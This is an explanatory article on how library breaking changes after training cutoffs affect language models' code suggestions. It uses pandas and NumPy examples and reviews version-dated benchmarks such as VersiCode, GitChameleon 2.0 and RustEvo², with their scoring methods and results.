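# Do language models' code suggestions stay accurate when libraries change after the training cutoff?

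## Library versions, breaking changes and training cutoffs

Large language models generate code from statistical patterns in a huge collection of existing text. That collection stops at some date, the training cutoff, but the software libraries that the code depends on keep changing. A suggestion can therefore be correct for the version of a library that most people used in 2022 and fail on the version a programmer has today.

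### Libraries, versions and pins

A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs use for common jobs. In the programming language Python, for example, pandas handles tables of data and NumPy does arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. The functions, object types and options that a library offers to other programs make up its application programming interface (API). The library's developers can freely rewrite its internal code as long as the API keeps working as before.

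A program uses a function by *calling* it: the programmer writes the function's name and, in brackets, the inputs. A function's signature lays down what such a call may look like. It consists of the name, the parameters (the slots for the inputs), their order, and the default value of any parameter that the caller may leave out. The pandas documentation gives these parameters and defaults for a function that adds rows to the bottom of a table, which pandas calls a DataFrame:

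```python
DataFrame.append(other, ignore_index=False, verify_integrity=False, sort=False)
```

Here `other` is the rows to add and is required. The remaining three parameters have defaults, so they are optional.

Library developers publish their work as a series of numbered releases, such as pandas 1.5.3 and pandas 2.0.0, and the old releases usually stay available after new ones appear. Each project therefore has to settle which release of each library it runs on. Its programmers record the choice in a dependency file, a short text file that the installation program reads. Two lines of one might look like this:

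```
pandas==1.5.3
plotly>=5.14
```

The double equals sign in the first line pins the version, so anyone who installs the project, now or in five years, gets exactly pandas 1.5.3. The second line only sets a minimum version for Plotly, a charting library, so the installer will normally fetch the newest compatible release. Teams pin versions to keep a working program working, but the project then stays on the old version as the library changes.

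### Four kinds of change

A breaking change makes code written for an earlier version of a library fail or give a different result. Developers often announce one in advance by deprecating part of the library, which means that it still works but people should stop using it because a later release may remove it.

| Kind of change | A real case | Effect on existing code |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Addition | NumPy 2.0 added `isdtype`, a function that tests what family a numeric type belongs to | None, as a rule. But new code that calls `isdtype` fails on NumPy 1.26 |
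| Removal or rename | pandas 2.0 removed `DataFrame.append` | Every call to the old name stops with an error |
| Signature change | pandas 1.0.0 changed the default of `sort` in `append` | Varies. A call that uses a dropped parameter fails; a call that relied on an old default runs and may give a different result |
| Behavioural change | NumPy 2.0 changed which numeric type some calculations return | The call looks the same and usually runs, but the result can differ |

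The `append` function went through two of these changes, with a deprecation in between, in a little over three years. In January 2020 pandas 1.0.0 changed the default of `sort`, so that a call joining two tables with differing columns stopped sorting those columns. Version 1.4.0, in January 2022, deprecated the function. Then came version 2.0.0 on April 3, 2023: pandas' *What’s new in 2.0.0* (2023) lists `append` among the removals, with `concat` as the replacement. The old and new ways of doing the same job look like this:

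```python
import pandas as pd

sales = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Lyon"], "units": [4]})
extra = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Turin"], "units": [7]})

old_way = sales.append(extra)         # works up to pandas 1.5, fails from 2.0
new_way = pd.concat([sales, extra])   # works in both
```

Under pandas 2.0 the `old_way` line stops the program with `AttributeError: 'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'`. The error was common enough that the technology site Built In published a tutorial on it, *How to Fix AttributeError*. Plotly's code also called `append`, and a month after the pandas release one of its developers, alexcjohnson (2023), replaced those calls with `concat` in *Px pandas2*. The repair was simple because `concat` had existed since at least pandas 0.13, so the same code could run on pandas versions from before and after the change. The developer tested it by comparing the charts produced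 under pandas 1.1.5 and pandas 2.0.1.

NumPy 2.0, which came out in June 2024, contains a break that is much harder to notice. NumPy stores each number in a format of fixed size, its numeric type. The type `float32` takes up 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits; `float64` takes up 64 bits and keeps about sixteen. When a calculation combines two types, NumPy has to pick one for the result, and the rule for that choice goes by the name of type promotion. Under the old rules the choice could depend on the values involved as well as on their types. The release notes from NumPy announce new rules, which a design document, NumPy's *NEP 50*, sets out, and they warn that mixed calculations may now return a different type and a less precise result. An ordinary Python number, such as the `1.0` below, now adopts the type of the NumPy number next to it:

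```python
import numpy as np

total = np.float32(16777216)
print(total + 1.0)
# NumPy 1.26 prints 16777217.0
# NumPy 2.0  prints 16777216.0
```

In NumPy 1.26 the sum is a `float64` and correct. In NumPy 2.0 it is a `float32`, which cannot represent 16,777,217, so NumPy rounds the answer back to 16,777,216. A loop that counts upwards this way gets stuck there. The difference is larger with small integer types. `np.uint8(100) + 200` gives 300 under the old rules and 44 under the new ones, because a `uint8` cannot exceed 255 and starts again from zero. NumPy prints a warning in the `uint8` case but not in the `float32` case, which is therefore a silent failure, meaning that the code runs without an error but gives a wrong result.

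The same release also removed about 10% of the names in NumPy's main module and about 80% of those in a secondary module, `numpy.lib`. According to NumPy, some of the API changes may not have triggered a deprecation warning in 1.26, so users could have had no notice of them. By comparison, pandas users who kept up with releases had fourteen months' notice that `append` would be removed.

### What a version number promises

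Both of these breaks came in releases that raised the first part of the version number. Many libraries follow the numbering convention in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), under which developers declare a public API, in documentation or in the code itself, and number every release major.minor.patch. A bug fix that leaves the API unchanged raises the patch number, so 1.4.0 becomes 1.4.1. An addition that is compatible with existing code raises the minor number, giving 1.5.0. Any incompatible change raises the major number, giving 2.0.0. A project that moves from 1.4 to 1.5 should therefore be safe, but one that moves to 2.0 will probably need some repairs. Libraries still at version 0 are an exception, since the convention lets them change anything at any time.

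In *Breaking Bad?* (2021), Ochoa and colleagues measured how well developers keep the promise on Maven Central, the main public store of libraries for the programming language Java. They repeated an earlier study with a changed protocol and new data, and found that 83.4% of all library upgrades complied. That figure includes major releases, which count as compliant however much they break. Among minor and patch releases, which should never break anything, 20.1% did. The share of minor and patch releases with breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

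Only 7.9% of client projects, meaning programs that use a library, were affected by a breaking change, mostly because the others never used the part that had changed. Those that did were very likely to break. The risk is probably higher for code from a language model, because the 7.9% averages over obscure parts of a library as well as popular ones, whereas a model's suggestions lean towards the functions with the most examples in its training data, such as `append`. The study also looks for changes in a library's declarations, roughly its signatures, so it would miss a change like NumPy's new promotion rules, which leaves every signature intact. It covers Java, so its figures may not apply to Python. Still, one in five is a high rate of breaking changes for releases whose version numbers are supposed to rule them out, so neither a programmer nor a model can tell from the version number alone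 whether old code still works.

### How far models lag behind

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives as the end of its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* explains that a model may not have information about anything that happened later. This includes new library releases.

Developers publish these dates in slightly different forms. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four current Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's pages for individual models, such as *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5*, separate the end of the training data from the end of "reliable knowledge", which is sensible because people keep writing about any month for years afterwards. Both dates are the same for these two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single date, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation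 GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of that model's release. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, both dates below come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry that draws on OpenAI's documentation. Google's dates appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card (a developer's summary of a model's design and limits), and in Google's *Gemini models*. The hosting service Melious lists the dates for Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download and run.

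| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Lag at release | Source |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months | OpenAI, Deutscher |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 (date of model card) | 5 to 6 months | Google DeepMind |
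| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 6 months | TrustList |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months | Google |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | April 2026 | 15 months | Melious |

Models fall further behind after release because people go on using them for a year or more. Anthropic will retire Claude Fable 5 no sooner than June 9, 2027, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives September 8, 2027 as the earliest end date for that model on Amazon's cloud service. Both dates are more than sixteen months after the model's training cutoff, which is long enough for a function to go from normal use to removal. For example, a model whose training data ended at the close of 2021, before pandas deprecated `append`, would on the same schedule still have been in service when pandas removed the function. Some models last even longer. Anthropic's list of cutoffs includes Claude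 Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5. NumPy 2.0 came out ten months after Opus 3's cutoff.

A model's knowledge of some subjects can also end before its published cutoff. Google DeepMind warns that in some domains the knowledge of Gemini 3.8 Flash may stop at January 2025, fourteen months before the stated date. Researchers call the date up to which a model actually knows a subject its effective cutoff.

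There are two kinds of mismatch. In the first, the library is newer than the model's knowledge. The model suggests a call from the last version in its training data, but the user has a later version that no longer accepts it. This should not happen now with pandas 2.0 and NumPy 2.0, since both came out before every cutoff in the table, but it recurs with each library that makes a breaking change after a model's cutoff.

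The other mismatch occurs when a project uses an older library version than the one the model tends to write code for. A company may have pinned NumPy 1.26 because another part of its system needs it. A model trained on plenty of recent code might then suggest `np.isdtype`, which is correct according to the current documentation but fails on the company's machines. A later training cutoff doesn't fix this problem and may make it worse, because each new model has seen more code for the latest versions while the project still uses the old one. The dependency file lists the pinned version, but a model has to guess if the file isn't in its prompt and it can't open it.

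Some suggestions work whether the user has the old or the new version of a library. The line with `pd.concat`, for example, runs on both pandas 1.1.5 and pandas 2.0.1. But `isdtype` does not exist in NumPy 1.26, so code that calls it will fail for users on that version.

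## How version-dated benchmarks are built and scored

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In a version-dated benchmark, every task belongs to one library version with a known release date, so researchers can compare how a model does on older and newer versions. The scoring rule has a large effect on the result. In one 2024 experiment, 59% of a model's answers were right under one rule and 23% under another.

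### Building one test item

Building a version-dated benchmark begins with finding changes in libraries. For *GitChameleon*, Islah, Gehring and colleagues (2024) manually read the change logs of popular Python libraries and noted deprecated functions, changed arguments, altered behaviour and new features. Their example of a renamed function is from pandas, where `concat` replaced `append` in 2023.

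Other teams automated the search. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024) compares the source code of each pair of consecutive versions, and *LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad et al., 2024) compares the documentation. But documentation can be incomplete. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has had a type called `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but its official documentation omitted the type until July 2024. For this reason, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) also inspects the installed packages.

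Any of these methods would find the pandas change. The release notes list the removal of `DataFrame.append`, its documentation page is gone, and `hasattr(pd.DataFrame, "append")` returns `True` in pandas 1.5.3 and `False` in 2.0.0. Reading release notes can also catch changes that leave every signature intact, such as NumPy's type-promotion rules, but it is slow. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) took about 350 hours of work for 328 problems.

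The next step is to date the change. `append` was deprecated in January 2022 and removed in April 2023. A test that runs code should use the removal date, since `append` kept working until then. The deprecation date still matters because a model with training data up to mid-2022 could have been trained on the deprecation notice, which recommends `concat`. Such a model might pass a 2023 item without any training data from 2023.

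Then someone has to write a small problem that needs the changed function, without giving its name away. A pandas item might look like this:

```python
# Use pandas 2.0.0.
# Return one table with the rows of `extra` below the rows of `sales`.
# Number the rows from 0.
import pandas as pd

def add_rows(sales: pd.DataFrame, extra: pd.DataFrame) -> pd.DataFrame:
    ...
```

The reference solution fills the gap with `return pd.concat([sales, extra], ignore_index=True)`, where `ignore_index` throws away the old row numbers. A test then calls the function and checks what comes back. Each `assert` line stops the program with an error if its condition is false:

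```python
a = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Lyon"], "units": [4]})
b = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Turin"], "units": [7]})
result = add_rows(a, b)
assert result["city"].tolist() == ["Lyon", "Turin"]
assert result.index.tolist() == [0, 1]
```

The test needs the exact library version, and often exact versions of other packages too. pandas 2.0.0 is older than NumPy 2.0 and does not work with it, so an installer that fetches the newest NumPy will produce a broken setup. The dependency file for this item therefore pins both:

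```
pandas==2.0.0
numpy==1.26.4
```

Misra and colleagues give every problem its own Docker container, an isolated environment with its own installed software, and confirm that their tests succeed there. Running an outdated answer to confirm that it fails is also useful. The outdated answer to the pandas item, `sales.append(extra, ignore_index=True)`, passes under 1.5.3 and stops with an error under 2.0.0. Neither GitChameleon paper describes such a check, and at least one item in the first version needed it.

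One benchmark item comes from the release notes of NumPy 1.25, which deprecated `np.alltrue` in favour of `np.all`. The task is to write a function that checks whether every element of an array is true, and the test compares the function's result with that of `np.all`. The item is meant to test whether the model knows about the replacement, but an answer that uses `np.alltrue` still passes because it returns the right value and only produces a warning. Setting Python to treat deprecation warnings as errors would make that answer fail.

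### Four ways to mark an answer

The strictest rule requires the model's text to match the reference solution character by character. A looser one only checks that the required function, here `concat`, appears. Wu and colleagues proposed a rule between these, the critical diff check (CDC). It requires valid code that calls the required function with the same number of parameters and the same named parameters as the reference. If the reference uses Python's `with` statement, the answer must too. A fourth method runs the code against tests.

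These rules disagree about quite ordinary answers to the pandas item:

| Answer | Same text | Uses `concat` | CDC | Test |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `pd.concat([sales, extra], ignore_index=True)` | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `pd.concat((sales, extra), ignore_index=True)` | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| `pd.concat([sales, extra], axis=0, ignore_index=True)` | fail | pass | fail | pass |
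| `pd.concat([sales, extra])` | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| `sales._append(extra, ignore_index=True)` | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| `sales.append(extra, ignore_index=True)` | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The second and third answers are correct, but one uses round brackets where the reference has square ones, and the other writes out a default that the reference leaves out. The fourth uses the right function but returns the wrong row numbers, with both rows numbered 0.

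The fifth answer, which uses `_append`, would pass a test, but a careful reviewer would probably reject it. The underscore marks the method as private, so pandas can change or remove it without notice. In the Stack Overflow thread *has the pandas append methods syntax changed*, NeedsToKnow (2023) reported that `_append` still worked in pandas 2.0.1.

Wu and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring rule matters, using problems with executable tests. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, filled gaps of different lengths in code. When the gap was a single name, 76% of its answers matched the reference and 71% passed the tests, so matching was a decent substitute for testing. When the gap was a block of several lines, 59% of its answers contained the required function, 32% passed CDC and only 23% passed the tests. Across the experiment's three models and four prompt settings, block-level CDC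 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with test results. CDC is therefore useful for ranking models, although it overstated GPT-4o's success by nine percentage points.

Misra and colleagues report both a test score and an API hit rate, the share of answers that call every function in the reference solution. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest hit rate in their main comparison, 52.8%, but passed the tests on only 40.8% of problems. OpenAI's o1 passed the tests on 51.2% of problems with a hit rate of 42.1%, because a program can often produce the right result without calling all the same functions.

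Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Researchers often draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed:

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is $c/n$, the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. A model that gets one answer right out of 20 has a Pass@1 of 5% on that problem and a Pass@10 of 50%. This difference is easy to overlook in headline figures. For example, Islah and colleagues give 39.9% for GPT-4o in their summary, which is its Pass@10, while its Pass@1 was 23.6%.

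### Two early benchmarks

VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval, both from 2024, were among the first large benchmarks to test models on specific library versions. Their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but some of the patterns they found still appear in later work.

VersiCode covers more than 300 Python libraries and over 2,000 versions released over nine years. Wu and colleagues took code from the libraries, from applications published with research papers, and from Stack Overflow. They blanked out a name, a line or a block and asked models to restore it for a stated version. Accuracy on single names fell steadily from versions released in 2015 to those released in 2023. They attribute the drop to old code dominating the training data, partly because old ways of calling a library usually keep working for years.

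Stating the library version in the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. When the prompt left out the import lines that show which libraries a program uses, the model correctly filled in 52.8% of single names with the version stated and 49.7% without it. When the prompt included import lines and the model had to write a whole block, it did slightly worse with the version (22.6%) than without it (24.8%).

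The results by year are based on exact matches because only a subset of VersiCode has tests. The search for changes covered only API and method names, so a function that behaves differently under the same name counts as unchanged. A steady decline over the years is different from a drop at a model's cutoff, and could occur just because older versions have had longer to accumulate examples.

Kuhar and colleagues built about 34,700 code-completion tasks covering eight Python libraries, including pandas and PyTorch. The method relies mostly on GitHub projects whose dependency files pin a library version. For PyTorch and the plotting library Matplotlib, they also generated tasks from the documentation. They labeled each function as introduced, deprecated, modified or unchanged. They scored answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's API calls that were correct with the share of the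 required calls that it made.

One result does look like the effect of a training cutoff. CodeGen 1.0, whose knowledge ends in 2022, scored 56.3 on functions that Matplotlib introduced in 2022, 44.1 on those from 2023 and 41.4 on those from 2024. Its overall Matplotlib score fell only from 60.0 to 58.6, presumably because most calls involve functions that did not change. An average over a whole library can therefore hide almost all of the loss. The result covers one old model and one library, with artificial tasks, but Kuhar and colleagues reasonably suggest that such tests could help estimate a model's cutoff.

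StarCoder2, a model released in 2024, did poorly on old functions too. It scored 38.6 on functions from 2019 versions of Matplotlib that the next version removed, compared with 61.8 for those versions overall.

Giving models the documentation for the right version raised scores much more than stating the version did. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 on Matplotlib with neither, 53.1 with the version and 66.7 with the documentation. The last score is probably higher than a programmer using the model would see, because another model wrote the search queries after seeing the correct answer, though it had been told not to reveal it.

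LibEvolutionEval's larger weakness is that it never runs the code. The pandas answer that leaves out `ignore_index` calls the right function, so it could score well even though its result is wrong.

### Versions a model has seen and versions it has not

Misra and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. Tests of what they call code evolution ask a model to write code for versions newer than those in its training data. If that data covers PyTorch 1.6 to 1.9, such a test would ask for PyTorch 2.0 or 2.1 code. One of their examples is RustEvo², a test set for the programming language Rust. Tests of version-conditioned generation ask the same model to write for a particular version it was trained on, such as 1.7 or 1.8. The model then has to distinguish that version from the others mixed together in its training data.

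The two tests correspond to two mismatches that programmers run into, a library newer than the model's knowledge and a project that stays on an old version. Calling a function that has been removed and calling one that does not exist yet can produce the same type of error, so telling the two apart requires comparing each item's date with the model's cutoff.

### GitChameleon 2.0

The first GitChameleon benchmark had 116 problems from 11 Python libraries. Its successor, presented in July 2026, has 328 problems from 26 libraries, including NumPy, pandas, PyTorch, Django and Flask. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, mostly from 2021 onward. Every prompt includes the required version, and the tests run on that exact version.

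Each problem has one short visible test, which researchers can use to give a model feedback, and a larger set of hidden tests, which determine the score. Zencoder, an AI coding agent built on GPT-4.1, wrote the hidden tests, and the researchers fixed errors partly by hand. The tests cover 96.5% of the code. GPT-4.1 is also one of the models evaluated, which is not ideal, although it scored no higher than the main competing models.

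The table shows the share of problems for which a model's code passed the hidden tests. In the first column, the model answers once from what it learned in training. In the second, it also receives the three best-matching pages that a search program finds in a collection of 536 documents. In the third, a model that fails the visible test receives the error message and tries again.

| Model | Single answer | With documents | With error feedback |
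| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.2% | not reported | not reported |
| o1 | 51.2% | not reported | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 48.8% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.6% | not reported | not reported |
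| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | not reported | 53.0% |

The leading commercial models in the original comparison scored between 48% and 51%. With 328 problems, the standard error is nearly three points, so their order means little. Gemini 3 Flash, added later, did somewhat better. The benchmark has no results for the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models that people use now, which may well score higher. Asking models to reason step by step first raised o3-mini from 44.5% to 50.9% but lowered o1 from 51.2% to 41.2%.

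Retrieval added about ten points for GPT-4.1, and the best result with documents was 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. The search program found only about half of the relevant pages, so a better one might raise scores further. But it searched only pages that the researchers had picked as relevant to some problem in the benchmark, and searching the full documentation of 26 libraries would be harder.

Error feedback helped most, but a model needs a test to get it, and the visible test checks the behaviour that the item is about. In a problem on the plotting library Seaborn, the error message from a failed test lists the two parameters to use instead of the outdated one. Scores also rose more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, which suggests that some repairs passed the visible test without solving the whole problem.

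Agents, which can search the web over several steps, had uneven results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo solved 41.7% of problems, and 55.3% once it could also run code with the right packages installed. GPT-4o solved 23.9% and 33.2% with the same two setups, well below the 49.1% it solved without tools. Being able to run code helped every combination of model and search tool except Gemini 1.5 Pro with Perplexity, which fell from 46.5% to 44.4%. In a separate test with the open-source Mini-SWE Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54.0% and GPT-5 Mini 36.3%.

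Commercial coding assistants did about as well as the better agents. Goose and Cline, both running GPT-4.1, solved 55.5% and 54.6% of the problems. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8%, the same as the model alone, although it had access to the internet and a command line. In one failure, an assistant had to compute a Bessel function under PyTorch 1.10. It searched the web three times but could not establish whether that version included the function, so it wrote its own approximation, which was too inaccurate for large inputs.

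The results by type of change are less certain. In the first GitChameleon, models did worst on changes in behaviour. In version 2.0, they did best on behaviour changes, at 55% to 65% without feedback, and worst on new features, at 25% to 50%. Behaviour changes are the rarest type in both sets, so a few problems could account for the reversal.

A score of 50% on GitChameleon 2.0 does not show how much accuracy a model loses because its knowledge is outdated. The benchmark's newest library versions are from 2023, and Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions from within the training period of most of the models they tested. Release year made no significant difference in most of the sets of results they broke down by year. Measuring the loss would require comparing each model's accuracy on library changes from before and after its cutoff.

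In many of the problems, knowing about newer library features can lead a model to the wrong answer. Misra and colleagues give an example on the project's website that asks for a statistical calculation under PyTorch 1.9. PyTorch has a function for it, `torch.special.log_ndtr`, but only from version 1.11, so a model that ignores the version will call it and fail. The right answer uses a different library, SciPy.

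The benchmark also lacks a matching set of problems about functions that never changed, so its results can't show how many failures are due to version changes. The Bessel function assistant, for example, failed on numerical accuracy, and some models would fail part of these problems in any version.

### How a fixed test set ages

An item about pandas removing `append` was a fair test of outdated knowledge when the removal happened, but it no longer is. Even Gemma 4, whose January 2025 cutoff is early for a model released in 2026, could have trained on 21 months of release notes, tutorials and repaired code about the removal. The item doesn't test knowledge of older versions either, because `concat` runs on both old and new pandas, and a model that always writes it will pass whichever version the prompt specifies. The `log_ndtr` problem remains a useful test for longer because the newer function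 fails on the older version.

A benchmark can stay current by adding new changes. pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (January 21, 2026) announces another round of breaking changes. They came after Gemma 4's cutoff but before Claude Fable 5.1's, which is June 2026, so an item based on them would test staleness in Gemma 4 but not in Claude Fable 5.1. The release's new `pd.col()`, a shorter way to refer to a column when calculating a new one, would make a poor item, because a model trained before the release can still pass by writing the small function programmers used previously.

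*EvoCodeBench* (2024) is a set of 275 coding tasks from real projects, with regular updates planned, perhaps every six months, to keep the tasks out of training data. That schedule may now be too slow, because Claude Fable 5.1 came out only two to three months after its training cutoff. Its training data could have included a test set released three months before the cutoff, with the next update still to come when the model was released.

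Scores on an updated benchmark also can't be compared directly with earlier scores. With one deterministic answer per problem, GPT-4o solved 25.0% of the first GitChameleon and 49.1% of the second, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 32.8% to 45.1%. The problems, tests and prompts had changed, and possibly the exact model versions, so the increases don't measure progress in the models.

The tasks can end up in training data too. When a benchmark tests versions that a model has already seen, the training data is meant to cover the library changes. If it also contains the reference solutions, the model has an unfair advantage, even if nobody intended it. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) made the problems and evaluation code public in *GitChameleon*, a preprint of the 2.0 paper, and anyone can now browse the solutions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A model with training data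 up to mid-2026 could have been trained on them, so an improved score might reflect better handling of versions or memorized solutions.

Researchers suspected from the start that models might have seen test material during training. Models did best on the part of VersiCode that came from Stack Overflow, and Wu and colleagues thought the site's heavy presence in training data might be the reason. Kuhar and colleagues warned that their models might have seen some of the test code, which came from public GitHub projects. The CodeUpdateArena benchmark avoids earlier exposure by inventing its library changes, but it loses that protection once a model trains on the published tasks.

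## Accuracy on changes released before and after the cutoff

*RustEvo²* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on Rust API changes released before and after the models' training cutoffs. Without access to documentation, five models solved an average of 56.1% of the tasks about earlier changes and 32.5% of the tasks about later ones. Some of this gap probably comes from the later tasks being harder.

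### How RustEvo² builds its tasks

A new version of Rust comes out about every six weeks, compared with once a year for Python. Liang and colleagues collected 588 API changes from the versions between 1.71 (July 2023) and 1.84 (January 2025). Of these, 380 are in Rust's standard libraries and 208 are in 15 popular third-party libraries (crates). They searched the release notes and compared the documentation and source code of successive versions. Comparing source code can reveal changes that the release notes leave out.

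The four kinds of change are signature changes, behavioural changes, deprecations and stabilisations. A stabilisation is Rust's form of an addition. New functions start out "unstable" and become officially supported when the developers stabilise them.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then wrote the tasks. Its prompts included the documentation for each change and real code from GitHub that used the API, with 20 lines of context. In separate steps it produced a task description that did not name the function, a reference solution, a test program and extra test cases. A judge model checked for faults, such as descriptions that revealed the answer. Liang and colleagues kept the 588 of 684 test programs that compiled and ran. These contain 2,574 test cases, an average of about 4.4 per task.

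Each test program runs the answer on various inputs, and also inspects the code to confirm that it uses the required API. The inspection matters because old ways of doing things often still work. In March 2024, for example, Rust 1.77 stabilised `first_chunk_mut`, which gives access to the first few elements of a list. Both of these functions set the first four bytes of a buffer to zero:

```rust
fn old_way(buf: &mut [u8]) {
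    if buf.len() >= 4 {
        let head = unsafe { &mut *(buf.as_mut_ptr() as *mut [u8; 4]) };
        *head = [0; 4];
    }
}

fn new_way(buf: &mut [u8]) {
    if let Some(head) = buf.first_chunk_mut::<4>() {
        *head = [0; 4];
    }
}
```

`old_way` uses `unsafe`, which marks code whose memory use the Rust compiler does not fully check, so `new_way` is better. Both work, but `old_way` can fail the benchmark because it doesn't call the new function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code like `old_way` when given a task like this, and switched to `first_chunk_mut` once the researchers told it about the change. Its cutoff was April 2024, a month after the function became stable, so the model had probably seen very little code that used the function.

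A RustEvo² score measures whether a model uses the current API. This is a stricter test than whether its code works, especially for stabilisations, because old code usually still runs after them.

### Results by kind of change

Liang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest Pass@1, 65.3%, and Grok-3 the lowest, 40.5%. The kind of change made about as much difference as the choice of model:

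| Kind of change | Tasks | Average Pass@1 | Lowest and highest model |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Stabilisation | 184 | 65.8% | 58.7% to 78.3% |
| Signature change | 185 | 58.2% | 32.4% to 72.4% |
| Deprecation | 24 | 40.4% | 20.8% to 75.0% |
| Behavioural change | 195 | 38.0% | 28.2% to 47.7% |

Every prompt included information about the relevant API, so these scores do not measure what the models remembered. Even with that information, nearly a third of the answers failed to use the API correctly. Behavioural changes were hard for every model, perhaps because a model can write a familiar call without accounting for the prompt's description of its new behaviour.

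This is the reverse of GitChameleon 2.0, where models did best on behavioural changes. RustEvo² has far more tasks on such changes, so its figure is less likely to depend on a few odd problems. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tasks, and it also had the highest score on behavioural changes, although it ranked near the middle overall. Liang and colleagues suggest that its architecture may be better suited to them. Its own tasks may also have been easier for it. The deprecation scores mean little because each task is worth four points.

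### The cutoff test

For the cutoff test, Liang and colleagues used 204 tasks from Rust 1.71 to 1.73, released between July and October 2023, and 220 tasks from Rust 1.81 to 1.84, released between September 2024 and January 2025. The cutoffs of all five models lie between the two periods, so the same tasks count as "before" and "after" for every model. Each model tried the tasks once from memory and once with the API information in the prompt. The table gives Pass@1 in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

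| Model | Cutoff | Before, no information | After, no information | Gap | Before, with information | After, with information | Gap |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| o1-mini | Oct 2023 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 31.3 | 73.0 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | 53.9 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 67.2 | 36.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mar 2024 | 52.9 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Jun 2024 | 54.4 | 35.9 | 18.5 | 73.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
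| DeepSeek-V3 | Jul 2024 | 57.4 | 34.1 | 23.3 | 71.6 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
| Average | | 56.1 | 32.5 | 23.6 | 70.9 | 41.4 | 29.5 |

With a few hundred tasks, some difference between the two sets would appear by chance. For a single model that scores exactly the average rates without information, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.561 \times 0.439}{204} + \frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{220}} \approx 0.047$$

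or 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 23.6 ± 9.2, or roughly 14 to 33 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation. Averaging five models does not shrink the interval by much, because they all answered the same tasks and an unusually hard task tends to be hard for all of them.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks ended up in each set. It would be just as narrow if the later tasks were systematically harder, and the gap would then be real but have little to do with training dates.

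The models still solved about 30% of the later tasks from memory. Liang and colleagues think the models inferred what a function does from its name or from similar functions in their training data.

### Missing knowledge or harder tasks

Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt widened the average gap between the earlier and later tasks from 23.6 to 29.5 points. The gap grew for all five models, although by only 0.3 points for o1-mini. The added information removed about a third of the failures on the earlier tasks and 13% of those on the later ones. If the gap came entirely from missing knowledge, adding the information should have closed most of it.

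The 5.9-point widening of the gap could be noise, since treating the two conditions as independent gives a margin of error of about 13 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both conditions use the same tasks, but calculating it would require the results for each task. The finding that the gap did not close is more reliable. With information, the gap was 29.5 points, with an interval of roughly 20 to 39.

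Liang and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. A model that has already seen many uses of a function may need only a reminder, whereas one that has never seen it has to learn it from a short description and may confuse versions. Familiarity could well be part of the reason, but the two sets contain different functions, and harder tasks in the newer set would produce the same pattern.

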